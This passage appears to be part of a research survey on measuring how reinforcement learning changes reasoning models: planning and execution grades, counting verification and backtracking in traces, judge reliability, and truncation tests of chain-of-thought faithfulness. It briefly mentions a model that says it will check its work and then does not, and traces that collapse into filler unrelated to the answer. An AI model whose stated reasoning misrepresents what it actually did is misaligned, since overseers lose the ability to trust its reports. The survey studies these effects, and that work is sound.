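If every AIME problem had five independent subproblems, the RL-trained model's 17.5% would correspond to about 71% accuracy per subproblem, and the starting model's 3.3% to about 51%. Training would then have considerably improved the model's work on single subproblems. But failures probably cluster on the hardest problems, so the true accuracy per subproblem would be lower than these estimates. The tester should therefore measure and report that accuracy directly instead of inferring it.

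A model can also solve a problem but fail the subproblems that someone else derived from it, because it may use a method that doesn't involve them. Some subproblems also have many correct answers. In the problem about fifth powers, the fourth subproblem asks for an upper bound on $n$, and a program that compares the answer with a single stored bound would reject other valid ones. A more damaging possibility is that the model remembers the answer to a published contest problem. This wouldn't help it with newly written subproblems, so it would show the same gap. Repeating the test on new contest problems would show how much of the gap comes from memorisation.

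Accuracy at each position in the chain and the number of subproblems answered correctly before the first mistake are more useful measures. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards models during training for answering ordered sub-questions whose answers only the checking program can see, found that correct answers to the early sub-questions predict success on the main problem. This may be partly because easy problems have easy sub-questions. Even so, an all-or-nothing score discards information about how many steps a model completes.

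### Grading the plan and its execution

Grading the model's own trace doesn't change the prompt, so it avoids the problem of models reacting badly to added text. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) used this method on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO on MATH and tested them on MATH-500. They name error checking as a third component but do not grade it, because small models do little of it.

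GPT-4.1-mini first summarised each reference solution as a list of its main steps, without the mathematical details. The models then wrote 64 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 1. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each solution attempted the approach in the summary, regardless of mathematical errors. If the solution did, GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether it carried out the steps without a critical error.

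Suppose that $V$ of $n$ solutions contain a valid plan and that $C$ of those also carry it out correctly. The two grades are

$$\text{plan grade} = \frac{V}{n}, \qquad \text{execution grade} = \frac{C}{V}.$$

Their product is $C/n$, the share of solutions that are sound throughout. This holds exactly even if planning and execution are not independent, because the execution grade only includes solutions with a valid plan. A tester can therefore divide a gain between the two parts. Suppose that, in 64 solutions, a model goes from 48 valid plans with 24 carried out correctly to 50 valid plans with 40 carried out correctly. At the old execution rate of one half, 50 plans would have produced 25 sound solutions. Better planning therefore accounts for one of the 16 extra sound solutions, and better execution for the other 15.

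Qin and colleagues found that even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems, but the larger models were far better at execution. GRPO improved execution in all three models and affected planning less. They conclude that execution is the main obstacle in school-level mathematics, though they expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions.

The plan grade measures agreement with one particular approach. For example, the judge marked one solution as having no valid plan when the model tried to solve an equation by testing whether 2 was a root, while the reference solution simplified the equation algebraically. Qin and colleagues argue that most MATH-500 problems have essentially one approach, with three or four steps on average. Olympiad problems often have several approaches, so a model that learned a new and better method could get a lower plan grade for using it.

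The execution grade is also stricter than a check of the final answer. Qin and colleagues print five randomly chosen execution failures, and in three of them the model's final answer was correct. In one of these, the model was asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500 as a decimal. It correctly wrote 0.274 and answered 4, but described the digits wrongly. Training that made explanations more accurate without changing the final answers would therefore raise the execution grade. Qin and colleagues report that the judge's labels closely matched their own reading of examples, but the reliability of judge models needs separate checks.

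A further difficulty is that the execution grade can fall when training adds valid plans on hard problems, even if the model carries out its plans as well as before. Suppose a model has a valid plan in all 64 of its solutions to an easy problem and carries it out 90% of the time. On a hard problem, it has a valid plan in 10 of 64 solutions and carries it out 20% of the time. Its execution grade over both problems is 81%. If training raises the number of valid plans on the hard problem to 40 and changes nothing else, the grade falls to 63%, because more of the graded solutions now come from the hard problem. This effect lowers the grade, so it can't explain why execution improved in Qin and colleagues' results. Testers can avoid it by calculating the execution grade for each problem separately and comparing the same problems before and after training.

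### Temperature distillation

Qin and colleagues also measured each problem's precision, the share of 64 answers that were correct, at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Before GRPO, a higher temperature lowered precision on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. After GRPO, precision was almost the same at every temperature. They call this temperature distillation, because training gives the model the consistency that a low temperature would otherwise provide.

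Temperature $T$ changes a token's probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks the correct token 94% of the time, and at 1.2 only 76% of the time. If training raises the correct token's probability to 0.99, the model picks it over 99% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 1.2. A single solution contains many such choices, so these differences accumulate.

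This explains why so much of an apparent gain can disappear when the tester lowers the starting model's temperature, as in Karan and Du's results. But it does not show which skill improved, because higher probabilities for the right tokens would make both the model's choice of method and its calculations more consistent. The claim about execution therefore depends on the grades.

Improvement depended on how often the starting model already solved a problem. Among the training problems, those with a precision of about 40% before GRPO improved most, by 45 points. Among the test problems, the largest gain was about 35 points, at a starting precision of about 60%. In this range, the starting model could already solve the problem by taking its most common answer across 64 attempts. GRPO made only two previously unsolved training problems solvable, and no test problems. Coverage with 64 attempts,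 at the best temperature for each model, did not grow significantly.

Qin and colleagues call this limit a coverage wall, defined as the value that pass@k approaches as the number of attempts grows indefinitely. Sixty-four attempts can't establish such a limit, since a model that fails a problem all 64 times may still have a success rate of nearly 5% on it. They also report that the starting model's pass@k on MATH-500 kept growing with the logarithm of $k$, so the curve had not levelled off by 64 attempts, the most their resources allowed. The result still agrees with most of the larger coverage tests.

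### Which errors became rarer

To find out why execution fails, Qin and colleagues inspected tree diagrams for 30 MATH-500 problems. Each tree shows the 64 solutions to one problem and branches wherever their wording differs. On one problem, the 1.5B model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block", although the choice made no difference to the mathematics. They suspect that the model relies on accidental associations from its training data, and that GRPO makes it less sensitive to them.

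They then had GPT-4.1-mini label the errors in the solutions with failed execution. GRPO greatly reduced elementary factual mistakes and basic contradictions. In one elementary mistake, the problem described a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. The model divided 21 by 6 instead of 3 to find the side length, so it gave the hexagon's perimeter as 21 inches instead of 42. Factual mistakes at high-school level did not become meaningfully rarer. Qin and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes a model steadier without teaching it new mathematics.

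The labels leave out a large part of execution, because the judge's instructions excluded computational and algebraic slips from factual mistakes. The analysis therefore can't show whether the RL-trained model calculates more accurately, which is one of the most likely ways for execution to improve.

Some high-school labels are also wrong. In one printed example, the model writes that the remainders of the Fibonacci numbers on division by 4 repeat every six terms, and it correctly answers that the 100th term leaves a remainder of 3. The judge marks this as a factual mistake and gives the period as 12. The correct period is 6, although the model did list some of the remainders wrongly. If such errors are common, they could hide a real reduction in high-school mistakes.

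Qin and colleagues tested for new knowledge without using a judge. They divided the MATH training problems into seven subjects, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all seven. If GRPO taught subject knowledge, a model trained on geometry should improve most on geometry. But the subject of the training problems made little difference. This is consistent with a general gain in reliability, but also with a better grasp of the answer format or the kind of quick adjustment to the task that Chen and colleagues' medical results suggested.

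SPARKLE's results for knowledge support the same conclusion. The RL-trained models still improved when they were given the facts they needed. If reinforcement learning had already taught them those facts, providing them should not have helped.

### An artificial task in which coverage can grow

Researchers using MATH can't control what a model saw in pretraining, so Qin and colleagues built a task for which they generated all the data. A small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, has to move through a graph with 20 states. At each step, one of 20 actions takes it to another state according to a fixed table that it has to learn.

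The prompt gives the first state and, in place of the actions, a second sequence of numbers in which each pair of neighbours identifies one action. For example, if a step from 3 to 11 always stands for action 7, the model has to recognise action 7 and then recall that it leads from the current state, 5, to state 14. Each problem has five to ten such steps. Recognising the actions corresponds to planning, and applying them corresponds to execution.

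The researchers pretrained the model on 200,000 sequences with extra tokens that hinted at the right action, so the model could partly rely on a shortcut. In the 128 sequences for reinforcement learning and the 512 for testing, the extra tokens were random. After pretraining, the model solved about 40% of new problems. GRPO had much the same effects as on MATH. Performance became steadier at high temperatures, the model improved more on its training problems than on the test ones, and coverage with 128 attempts grew only slightly.

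Three changes to the task made coverage grow more:

- removing the misleading hints from the data;
- reducing the number of possible actions;
- using four times as many problems for reinforcement learning.

Qin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can widen coverage when a model can explore new actions and apply what it finds to problems with a similar structure. The third change is relevant to the disagreement about coverage because several studies that found no growth trained on only a few thousand problems. However, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that new solutions are easier to find by sampling in a task with so few states than in real mathematics.

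The main results also measure success on whole problems, so they do not show whether planning or execution improved. The task is well suited to testing this because the model writes down every action and every state. A program could grade the actions as the plan and the resulting states as the execution, without a judge.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree about planning

Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps models form their own strategies, while Qin and colleagues find that it mostly improves execution. SPARKLE tests how a model responds to a plan it is given, and Qin and colleagues' plan grade tests whether the model's approach matches a reference. Neither measures how good the model's own plans are. If a model learned during training to write a Python program instead of using the reference method, Wang and colleagues would count that as a better strategy,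 but a judge looking for the reference steps might mark it as having no plan.

The models and problems also differed. Wang and colleagues started from a raw pretrained model and included olympiad and AIME problems. Qin and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and used MATH-500, on which even their smallest model usually planned correctly, so planning had little room to improve. The findings are compatible on MATH-500, because if RL-trained models already have valid plans for most problems, supplying another should not help much, and in SPARKLE it didn't. The evidence that planning improves on harder problems is weak because it comes mainly from how models respond to supplied plans.

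Swapping plans between the two models could decide the question. The starting model and the RL-trained model would each write a plan for every problem, leaving out any calculated results that might give away the answer. Each model would then carry out its own plans and the other's. The table shows invented scores, in per cent, for three possible effects of training.

| Plan from | Executed by | Training improved execution | Training improved planning | Training taught plans that suit only the trained model |
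|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| RL-trained model | Starting model | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Starting model | RL-trained model | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 55 | 55 | 55 |

An ordinary comparison covers only the first and last rows, where all three explanations predict the same rise from 40% to 55%. Their predictions differ only in the middle rows. Qin and colleagues' conclusion predicts the first pattern, while Wang and colleagues' claim about strategies suited to the model's own reasoning is closest to the third.

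The experiment would be scored on final answers, so it would need neither a judge nor a reference plan. It should start from an instruction-tuned model, since a raw one may be unable to follow a supplied plan. It should also include plans written for unrelated problems, to measure the effect of the added text. To cover both studies' claims, it would have to include MATH-500 and several hundred harder problems published after the models' pretraining.

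## Counting behaviours in the written reasoning

To measure how often a model checks a result, gives up on a failing approach or sets itself a smaller target, a tester counts these behaviours in traces from the starting model and the RL-trained model on the same problems. Grades for planning and execution measure only how well the model does those parts of a solution. Counting is the most direct test of the frequency claim, and it requires no new training or change to the prompt. The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as an instance and what they divide the count by.

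### Defining the behaviours

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studies four behaviours, chosen because they are easy to identify and differ from plain step-by-step reasoning. Several later studies use the same four. The paper studies them in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

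A definition also needs near misses, which are cases that resemble the behaviour but don't count. Otherwise, two people will count different things. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about what each label excludes. The table follows its definitions, with invented examples based on the Countdown puzzle above.

| Behaviour | Definition | Example | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
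| Verification | Testing a result against a condition | "30 + 4 − 3 is 31, which is not 32" | "30 + 4 − 3 is 31" (only calculates) |
| Backtracking | Abandoning a failed approach for another | "Adding won't work, so I'll multiply by 4 instead" | "Wait, 30 + 4 − 3 is 31, yes" (no change of course) |
| Subgoal setting | Announcing an intermediate target before working on it | "First I'll make 8 from 25, 30 and 3" | "30 − 25 + 3 is 8" (announces no target) |
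| Backward chaining | Working from the goal to what it requires | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8" | "(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is 8 × 4" (simplifies forwards) |

Pardinas and colleagues added four more labels (problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer and non-productive steps) so that every part of a trace has a label. Non-productive steps repeat an earlier result or add filler. If a check fails and the model then tries something else, the check counts as verification and the change of approach as backtracking.

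Some steps are hard to classify. For example, "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8" works backwards from the goal but also sets an intermediate target. Successful checks are a bigger problem. The instructions require the judge model to label a step as non-productive if its conclusion appeared earlier, even if the step looks like verification. A check that confirms a result always repeats an earlier conclusion, so the judge may label successful checks as non-productive and count only failed ones as verification.

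### Splitting and labelling a trace

In Pardinas and colleagues' method, GPT-5.4 first cuts the trace into steps. The steps must reproduce the original text exactly when joined, so a program can detect whether GPT-5.4 has left out a repetition or tidied a sentence. GPT-5.4 then gives each step one label. Gandhi and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the four behaviours.

Long traces are hard to label in one pass. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a judge to classify errors in physics solutions. When given whole traces of more than 10,000 tokens, the judge often attributed the final answer to mistakes in approaches the model had already abandoned. Labelling line by line also failed, because one logical step could cover several lines and one line could contain several steps. With a large set of labels,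 the judge switched between labels from run to run, and human experts often found both choices equally valid. The researchers settled on four types of error.

They also had the judge delete abandoned approaches and self-corrections before it classified the errors. That makes sense for finding the error behind a wrong answer, but it removes the evidence of backtracking. To count backtracking, they searched the complete traces for 13 patterns of corrective wording, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake".

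### Comparing the judge with human labels

People should label a sample of the same traces without knowing which model wrote them. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to count instances of the four behaviours in each of 80 traces, and compared its counts with those of a human rater and a second judge, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | Gemini and human | Gemini and GPT-5.2 |
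|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Backtracking | 0.921 | 0.829 |
| Subgoal setting | 0.559 | 0.810 |
| Backward chaining | 0.578 | 0.756 |

The figures are intraclass correlations. For two raters, the version they used is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_{\text{traces}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{traces}} + MS_{\text{error}}},$$

where $MS_{\text{traces}}$ measures how much the counts vary between traces and $MS_{\text{error}}$ measures the disagreement that remains after removing any constant difference between the raters. If a human counts 0, 2 and 4 backtracks in three traces and the judge counts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge's average is twice the human's. A tester should therefore report the average counts as well.

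The two judges agreed with each other on subgoal setting much more than Gemini agreed with the human. Two language models can share a misreading, so agreement between judges can't replace human labels. The high figure for verification may not carry over to other tasks, because 50 of the 80 traces came from Countdown, where a failed check usually has an obvious form, such as "which is not equal to 22".

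A judge's errors do the most damage when they differ between the two models. Precision is the share of the judge's labels that are right, and recall is the share of real instances that it finds. The true count is then

$$\text{true count} = \text{judge's count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose the judge finds 4 backtracks per trace in the starting model and 6 in the RL-trained model, with a precision of 0.9 for both. If its recall is 0.6 for the first model and 0.9 for the second, both models actually backtrack 6 times per trace. Recall could easily differ like this, because training might replace vague wording with stock phrases that a judge recognises more easily. The tester should therefore measure precision and recall separately for each model. Pardinas and colleagues report no comparison with human labels, so their results depend on GPT-5.4 making similar errors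 on both models.

### Length, difficulty and empty phrases

A longer trace contains more of everything. Suppose that a starting model writes 4,000 tokens per trace and backtracks 6 times, and that the RL-trained model writes 8,000 tokens and backtracks 12 times. Backtracks per trace have doubled, but the rate has not changed:

$$\frac{6}{4{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = \frac{12}{8{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = 1.5 \text{ per 1,000 tokens}.$$

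Backtracking can increase while its rate per token stays the same. If every backtrack starts a new attempt of about 670 tokens, extra backtracking makes the trace longer, and dividing by length hides the increase. The count per trace measures how often the model changes course before it answers, while the rate measures how much of its writing consists of such changes. A tester should report both, along with the trace length.

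*Apriel-Reasoner* shows how much a measured change in backtracking can depend on whether it is counted per trace or per token. Pardinas and colleagues trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and three other kinds of task, then compared its AIME 2025 traces with those of its starting model. Backtracking rose from 5.6% to 6.4% of steps. The number of steps per trace was about the same, so backtracks per trace rose by roughly 14%. But the RL-trained model used about 35% fewer tokens per step on correct answers. If that also held for wrong answers, backtracks per 1,000 tokens rose by about 76%.

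Because shares of steps must add up to 100%, the fall in non-productive steps from 21.4% to 14.2% would by itself raise the shares of the other labels. As a share of the remaining steps, backtracking rose only from 7.1% to 7.5%, while verification rose from 6.7% to 9.4%. The increase in verification is therefore the firmer result, if the labels are right. The reward also included a penalty for answers close to the token limit, so the shorter steps and reduced repetition may come from that penalty rather than from the reward for correct answers.

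Counts also depend on how hard the problems are. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more questions, disagreements and changes of perspective on harder problems, whether they measured difficulty by a judge's rating or by how many of four other models failed the problem. Comparing two models on different problems can therefore mislead, and so can comparing only their correct answers. Suppose a model backtracks 5 times on an easy problem and 30 times on a hard one, both before and after training. If it could solve only the easy problem before training and can now solve both, its average for correct answers rises from 5 to 17.5, even though it backtracks no more on either problem.

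Counting phrases adds another error, because a model can write "wait" and carry on as before, like the one that said it would check its goldfish poem and then didn't. Woodward and colleagues left "Hmm" and "Actually" out of their patterns for this reason. A model can also keep a behaviour but stop writing the words for it. Early in Gandhi and colleagues' training run, Qwen2.5-3B wrote explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. A phrase count would show verification disappearing, although the model still stopped at the right combination.

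### Where backtracking went in the quantum field theory study

Woodward and colleagues trained one copy of the 7B version of R1-Distill with reinforcement learning on quantum field theory problems whose answers a program could check. They fine-tuned another copy on correct traces that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had written for the same dataset. The original model and the two trained copies each attempted 80 problems 100 times. In the table, the rates and the values marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages.

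| | Starting model | RL-trained | Fine-tuned on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracks per trace, all attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Tokens per trace, all attempts | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |
| Correct attempts | 3,594 | 5,399 | about 5,400 |
| Wrong attempts | 9,406 | about 9,200 | 12,477 |
| Backtracks per 1,000 tokens, correct attempts | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
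| Backtracks per 1,000 tokens, wrong attempts | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the total amount of backtracking. After training, correct attempts contained 60% more backtracking and wrong attempts 12% less. Woodward and colleagues interpret this as a shift of effort towards problems the model can solve. The traces of correct attempts also became 50% longer, so their rate of backtracking per 1,000 tokens rose by only about 6%.

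Some of the shift probably comes from problem difficulty. Accuracy on this kind of problem rose from 39% to 54%, so about 15% of attempts moved from the wrong group to the correct one. If those attempts had kept the starting model's average for wrong attempts, 31.4 backtracks, the average for correct attempts would have risen to about 18 without any change in behaviour. That would account for about two-thirds of the rise to 20.6. Difficulty could explain the whole rise only if the newly correct attempts had averaged about 41 backtracks, well above the average for wrong attempts. This seems unlikely, because training usually helps first with problems the model could almost solve already. Some of the redistribution may therefore be real, but less than the raw figures suggest. Comparing correct attempts problem by problem would give a better estimate, and 100 attempts per problem should be enough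 for many of the 80 problems.

The total is more reliable because it does not depend on which attempts succeeded, and both models attempted the same problems. It also makes the contrast with fine-tuning clearer. The fine-tuned model backtracked less in both correct and wrong attempts, even though it wrote longer traces. The count may be low because the model learned its teacher's wording for corrections, which the 13 patterns might miss. Woodward and colleagues checked the patterns by reading more than 400 traces, but they would need to measure recall separately for the fine-tuned model to rule this out.

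The starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces and already backtracked 24 times per attempt, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning does to a raw pretrained model that rarely backtracks.

The error counts also need careful interpretation. On the 20 problems that improved most with reinforcement learning, wrong attempts fell from 1,378 to 480, and major factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt. Other types of error stayed at similar rates. Woodward and colleagues conclude that training mainly grounded the model in correct physics knowledge. But their "factual" label also covers misreading the problem and contradicting an earlier result, so more careful reading could also explain the fall. Fine-tuning produced a similar fall. On ten problems that improved greatly with both methods, factual errors fell from 0.55 per wrong attempt to 0.28 with reinforcement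 learning and 0.32 with fine-tuning.

### Traces as paths and graphs

A tester who counts named behaviours can find only the ones they thought to look for. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, instead measured how varied a model's traces are and how they connect. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, here on traces from a stronger model.

They first sampled 256 traces per problem and separated the correct ones from the wrong ones. Within each set they compared every pair of traces by the short runs of characters they share, then grouped traces that were similar enough. Each group counts as one distinct path. The table gives the average number of paths for the 1.5B models.

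| Model | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| After RL (Oat-Zero) | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| After SFT (R1-Distill) | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| After SFT, then RL (Nemotron) | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning removed many of the wrong paths, and fine-tuning added correct ones. Matsutani and colleagues think this is one reason it works well to fine-tune first and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

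A more accurate model produces fewer wrong samples, which alone would reduce the number of wrong paths. But if accuracy rose from 10% to 30%, wrong samples would fall by only 22%, too little to halve the number of wrong paths. The number of correct paths is better evidence because it fell in most comparisons even though reinforcement learning produced more correct samples. This fits the loss of coverage in repeated sampling. However, the method compares wording, so it can count two traces that take the same approach in different words as two paths.

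For a closer view, Matsutani and colleagues split every trace into sentences and turned each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. They sorted the sentences from all four models into 2,000 clusters and treated each cluster as a point in a graph. A trace becomes a path from point to point, and the 256 traces for one problem together form the graph. They then ranked the points by how often the traces visited them. The visits $X$ fall roughly exponentially with rank $R$:

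$$\log_{10} X(R) = \alpha - \beta R.$$

A larger $\beta$ means a few points receive most of the visits. Visits fall tenfold over 50 ranks when $\beta = 0.02$ and over 20 ranks when $\beta = 0.05$. Reinforcement learning multiplied $\beta$ by about 2.5, while fine-tuning cut it to about a third. The same pattern held for how many neighbours each point has and how often it lies on the shortest route between two others. Reinforcement learning thus concentrates a model's reasoning in a small set of frequently used steps, while fine-tuning spreads it over many.

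Trace length may explain part of the contrast. In Wu, Tu and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill's median answer on AIME 2024 was about 15 times as long as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's. A longer trace has more sentences and so more chances to reach rarely visited points, which would flatten the ranking even if the model reasoned in the same way. The RL and SFT models also learned from different data, and Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for this difference.

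They also found more loops among groups of four neighbouring points after either kind of training, and they take these loops to reflect backtracking and verification. But the graph combines many traces, so if one trace goes from A to D through B and another goes from A to D through C, the graph contains a loop although neither trace turned back. To count backtracking, they would have to look for returns to an earlier point within single traces.

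### Conversations inside a trace

Kim and colleagues used a different set of behaviours, taken from conversation. Their judge counted questions that the trace goes on to answer, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 8,262 problems. Their statistical model compared traces for the same problem and adjusted for trace length.

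After these adjustments, the share of traces in which answered questions appeared more than once was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. The difference was 21.3 points for shifts of perspective and 19.1 for reconciliation. For QwQ-32B the differences were larger, ranging from 29.3 to 45.9 points across the four behaviours. Longer traces and harder problems therefore do not explain the contrast. However, the judge's labels agreed only moderately with the human rater's for answered questions (0.634) and reconciliation (0.664).

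Neither comparison isolates reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same pretrained model, but DeepSeek-R1 was not trained from DeepSeek-V3, and its training also included fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Kim and colleagues' own training run is better evidence of where the behaviours come from. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a raw pretrained model, on Countdown with rewards only for accuracy and format, and counted the behaviours every ten steps on 1,024 separate problems. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Conflicts and answered questions became more common throughout the 250 steps. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation changed little.

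Kim and colleagues make the larger claim that reasoning models simulate a "society of thought", a group of voices with different personalities and expertise. A judge estimated how many voices each trace contained and which voice "spoke" each part. To test the judge, they gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not measure how often the judge finds several voices in a text by one person. The counts support the narrower finding that these models question and contradict themselves more often.

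### The "aha moment"

One trace from the middle of training can't establish that reinforcement learning created a behaviour, because it doesn't show how often earlier checkpoints did the same thing. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 used the phrase "aha moment" for one such trace, in which an intermediate checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1-Zero interrupted its own solution to re-examine it. The trace became a popular example of reinforcement learning creating a new behaviour.

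In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the starting models already wrote such reflections, including the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. Gandhi and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviours on Countdown much more often than Llama-3.2-3B. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still did little backtracking. Whether reflection looks new after training therefore depends partly on the starting model.

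The 2026 studies suggest that "aha moment" is a poor name for how reflection develops during training. In Kim and colleagues' run, the conversational behaviours grew over many steps and at different times. Zhang and colleagues' model already wrote "Wait" occasionally before training made it common. In the quantum field theory study, the starting model backtracked so often that training did not increase the total. Reinforcement learning can make reflection much more common, but these counts give no reason to think that it usually creates the behaviour.

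### Why a count does not show that a behaviour helps

Comparing correct and wrong attempts does not reliably show whether a behaviour is useful. In the quantum field theory study, the starting model's wrong attempts contained more than twice as many backtracks as its correct ones. This may not mean that backtracking does harm, since a model has more reason to backtrack when its approach is failing.

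To separate these effects statistically, Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy comes from the conversational behaviours, either directly or through their effect on verification, backtracking and the other two. They found that both routes contributed. The estimate is valid only if no other difference between the models affects both the behaviours and the accuracy. For example, if training made a model better at arithmetic and also more inclined to question itself, some of the gain from better arithmetic would be wrongly attributed to the questions. More traces or a better judge would not solve this. To find out whether a check or a change of course helps to produce the answer, a tester has to remove or alter it and see whether the answer changes.

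## Changing the written reasoning to see whether it affects the answer

The simplest way to alter a trace is to cut it short and make the model answer at once. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need the missing part. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) applied this test, and another that inserts a mistake into the trace, to a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. Researchers have since developed finer-grained versions of both tests and applied them to models trained with RLVR.

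### How much the answer depends on the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues call their version of the truncation test Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). The model first answers a question normally, which gives a trace of $T$ tokens and a final answer. The tester then keeps only the first $k$ tokens, has the model answer immediately and records the probability $p_k$ that it assigns to its original answer. After the full trace, this probability is $p_T$. CIR is the average distance between the two over all cutting points:

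$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else, so the formula is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if they are 0 and 1.

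Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full trace. If the probability is also 0.9 at every earlier cut, CIR is 0, and the model had settled on the answer before it wrote anything. If the probability is 0.1 during the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on, each cut in the first half contributes 0.53, and CIR is 0.27. If it instead rises to 0.9 after a fifth of the trace, and the model spends the rest checking the answer, CIR is only 0.11, although the early reasoning was just as necessary. So learning to check results at length could lower a model's score. Plotting $p_k$ along the trace avoids this because it shows where the answer became likely.

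The companion measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can recover the answer from the trace alone. A program first deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. GPT-4o-mini then uses the trace to produce an answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. Each trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and SR is the average over many traces. In one training run, a trace for a geometry problem shrank to an instruction to use the formula for a triangle's orthocentre, with letters in place of the coordinates, so nobody could work out the answer from it without the question.

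A clear explanation that the model writes after settling on its answer has high sufficiency but low causal importance, and a vague trace that the model relies on has the reverse. A trace can also pass SR even if it leaves out some of the necessary steps.

### Training the same model without a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of 40 puzzle tasks, and SR fell on 17 of them and CIR on 19. When they trained a small Llama model on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, its whole trace became "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's description of the format.

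The copies trained to answer directly had the same settings but no room for reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote a trace finished about 5 points lower on average than those that answered directly. Where either score ended high, the copies that wrote a trace finished 18 points higher. This comparison is a useful check on truncation because each model answers in the way it practised, whereas truncation forces a model to answer at points where it would normally keep writing. However, the comparison requires a second training run per task, and it can't show which behaviour in the trace helps because it tests the trace as a whole.

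SR, like CIR, rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the other tasks, it fell in 63% of cases. Scores before training also predicted scores afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR, so where the trace had little effect on the answer before training, it usually had little effect afterwards.

The results were better on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the model's accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The puzzle results may therefore not apply to contest problems, which are harder to answer without written reasoning. The 45-point gain in accuracy also suggests that the 50-point threshold is not sharp.

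### Two ways to make the trace matter

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies for low scores. One is to fine-tune the model on a few worked traces before reinforcement learning. They did this for eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, using traces from OpenAI's o3-mini without the final answers. The table shows approximate scores at the end of the reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning.

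| Worked traces used | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

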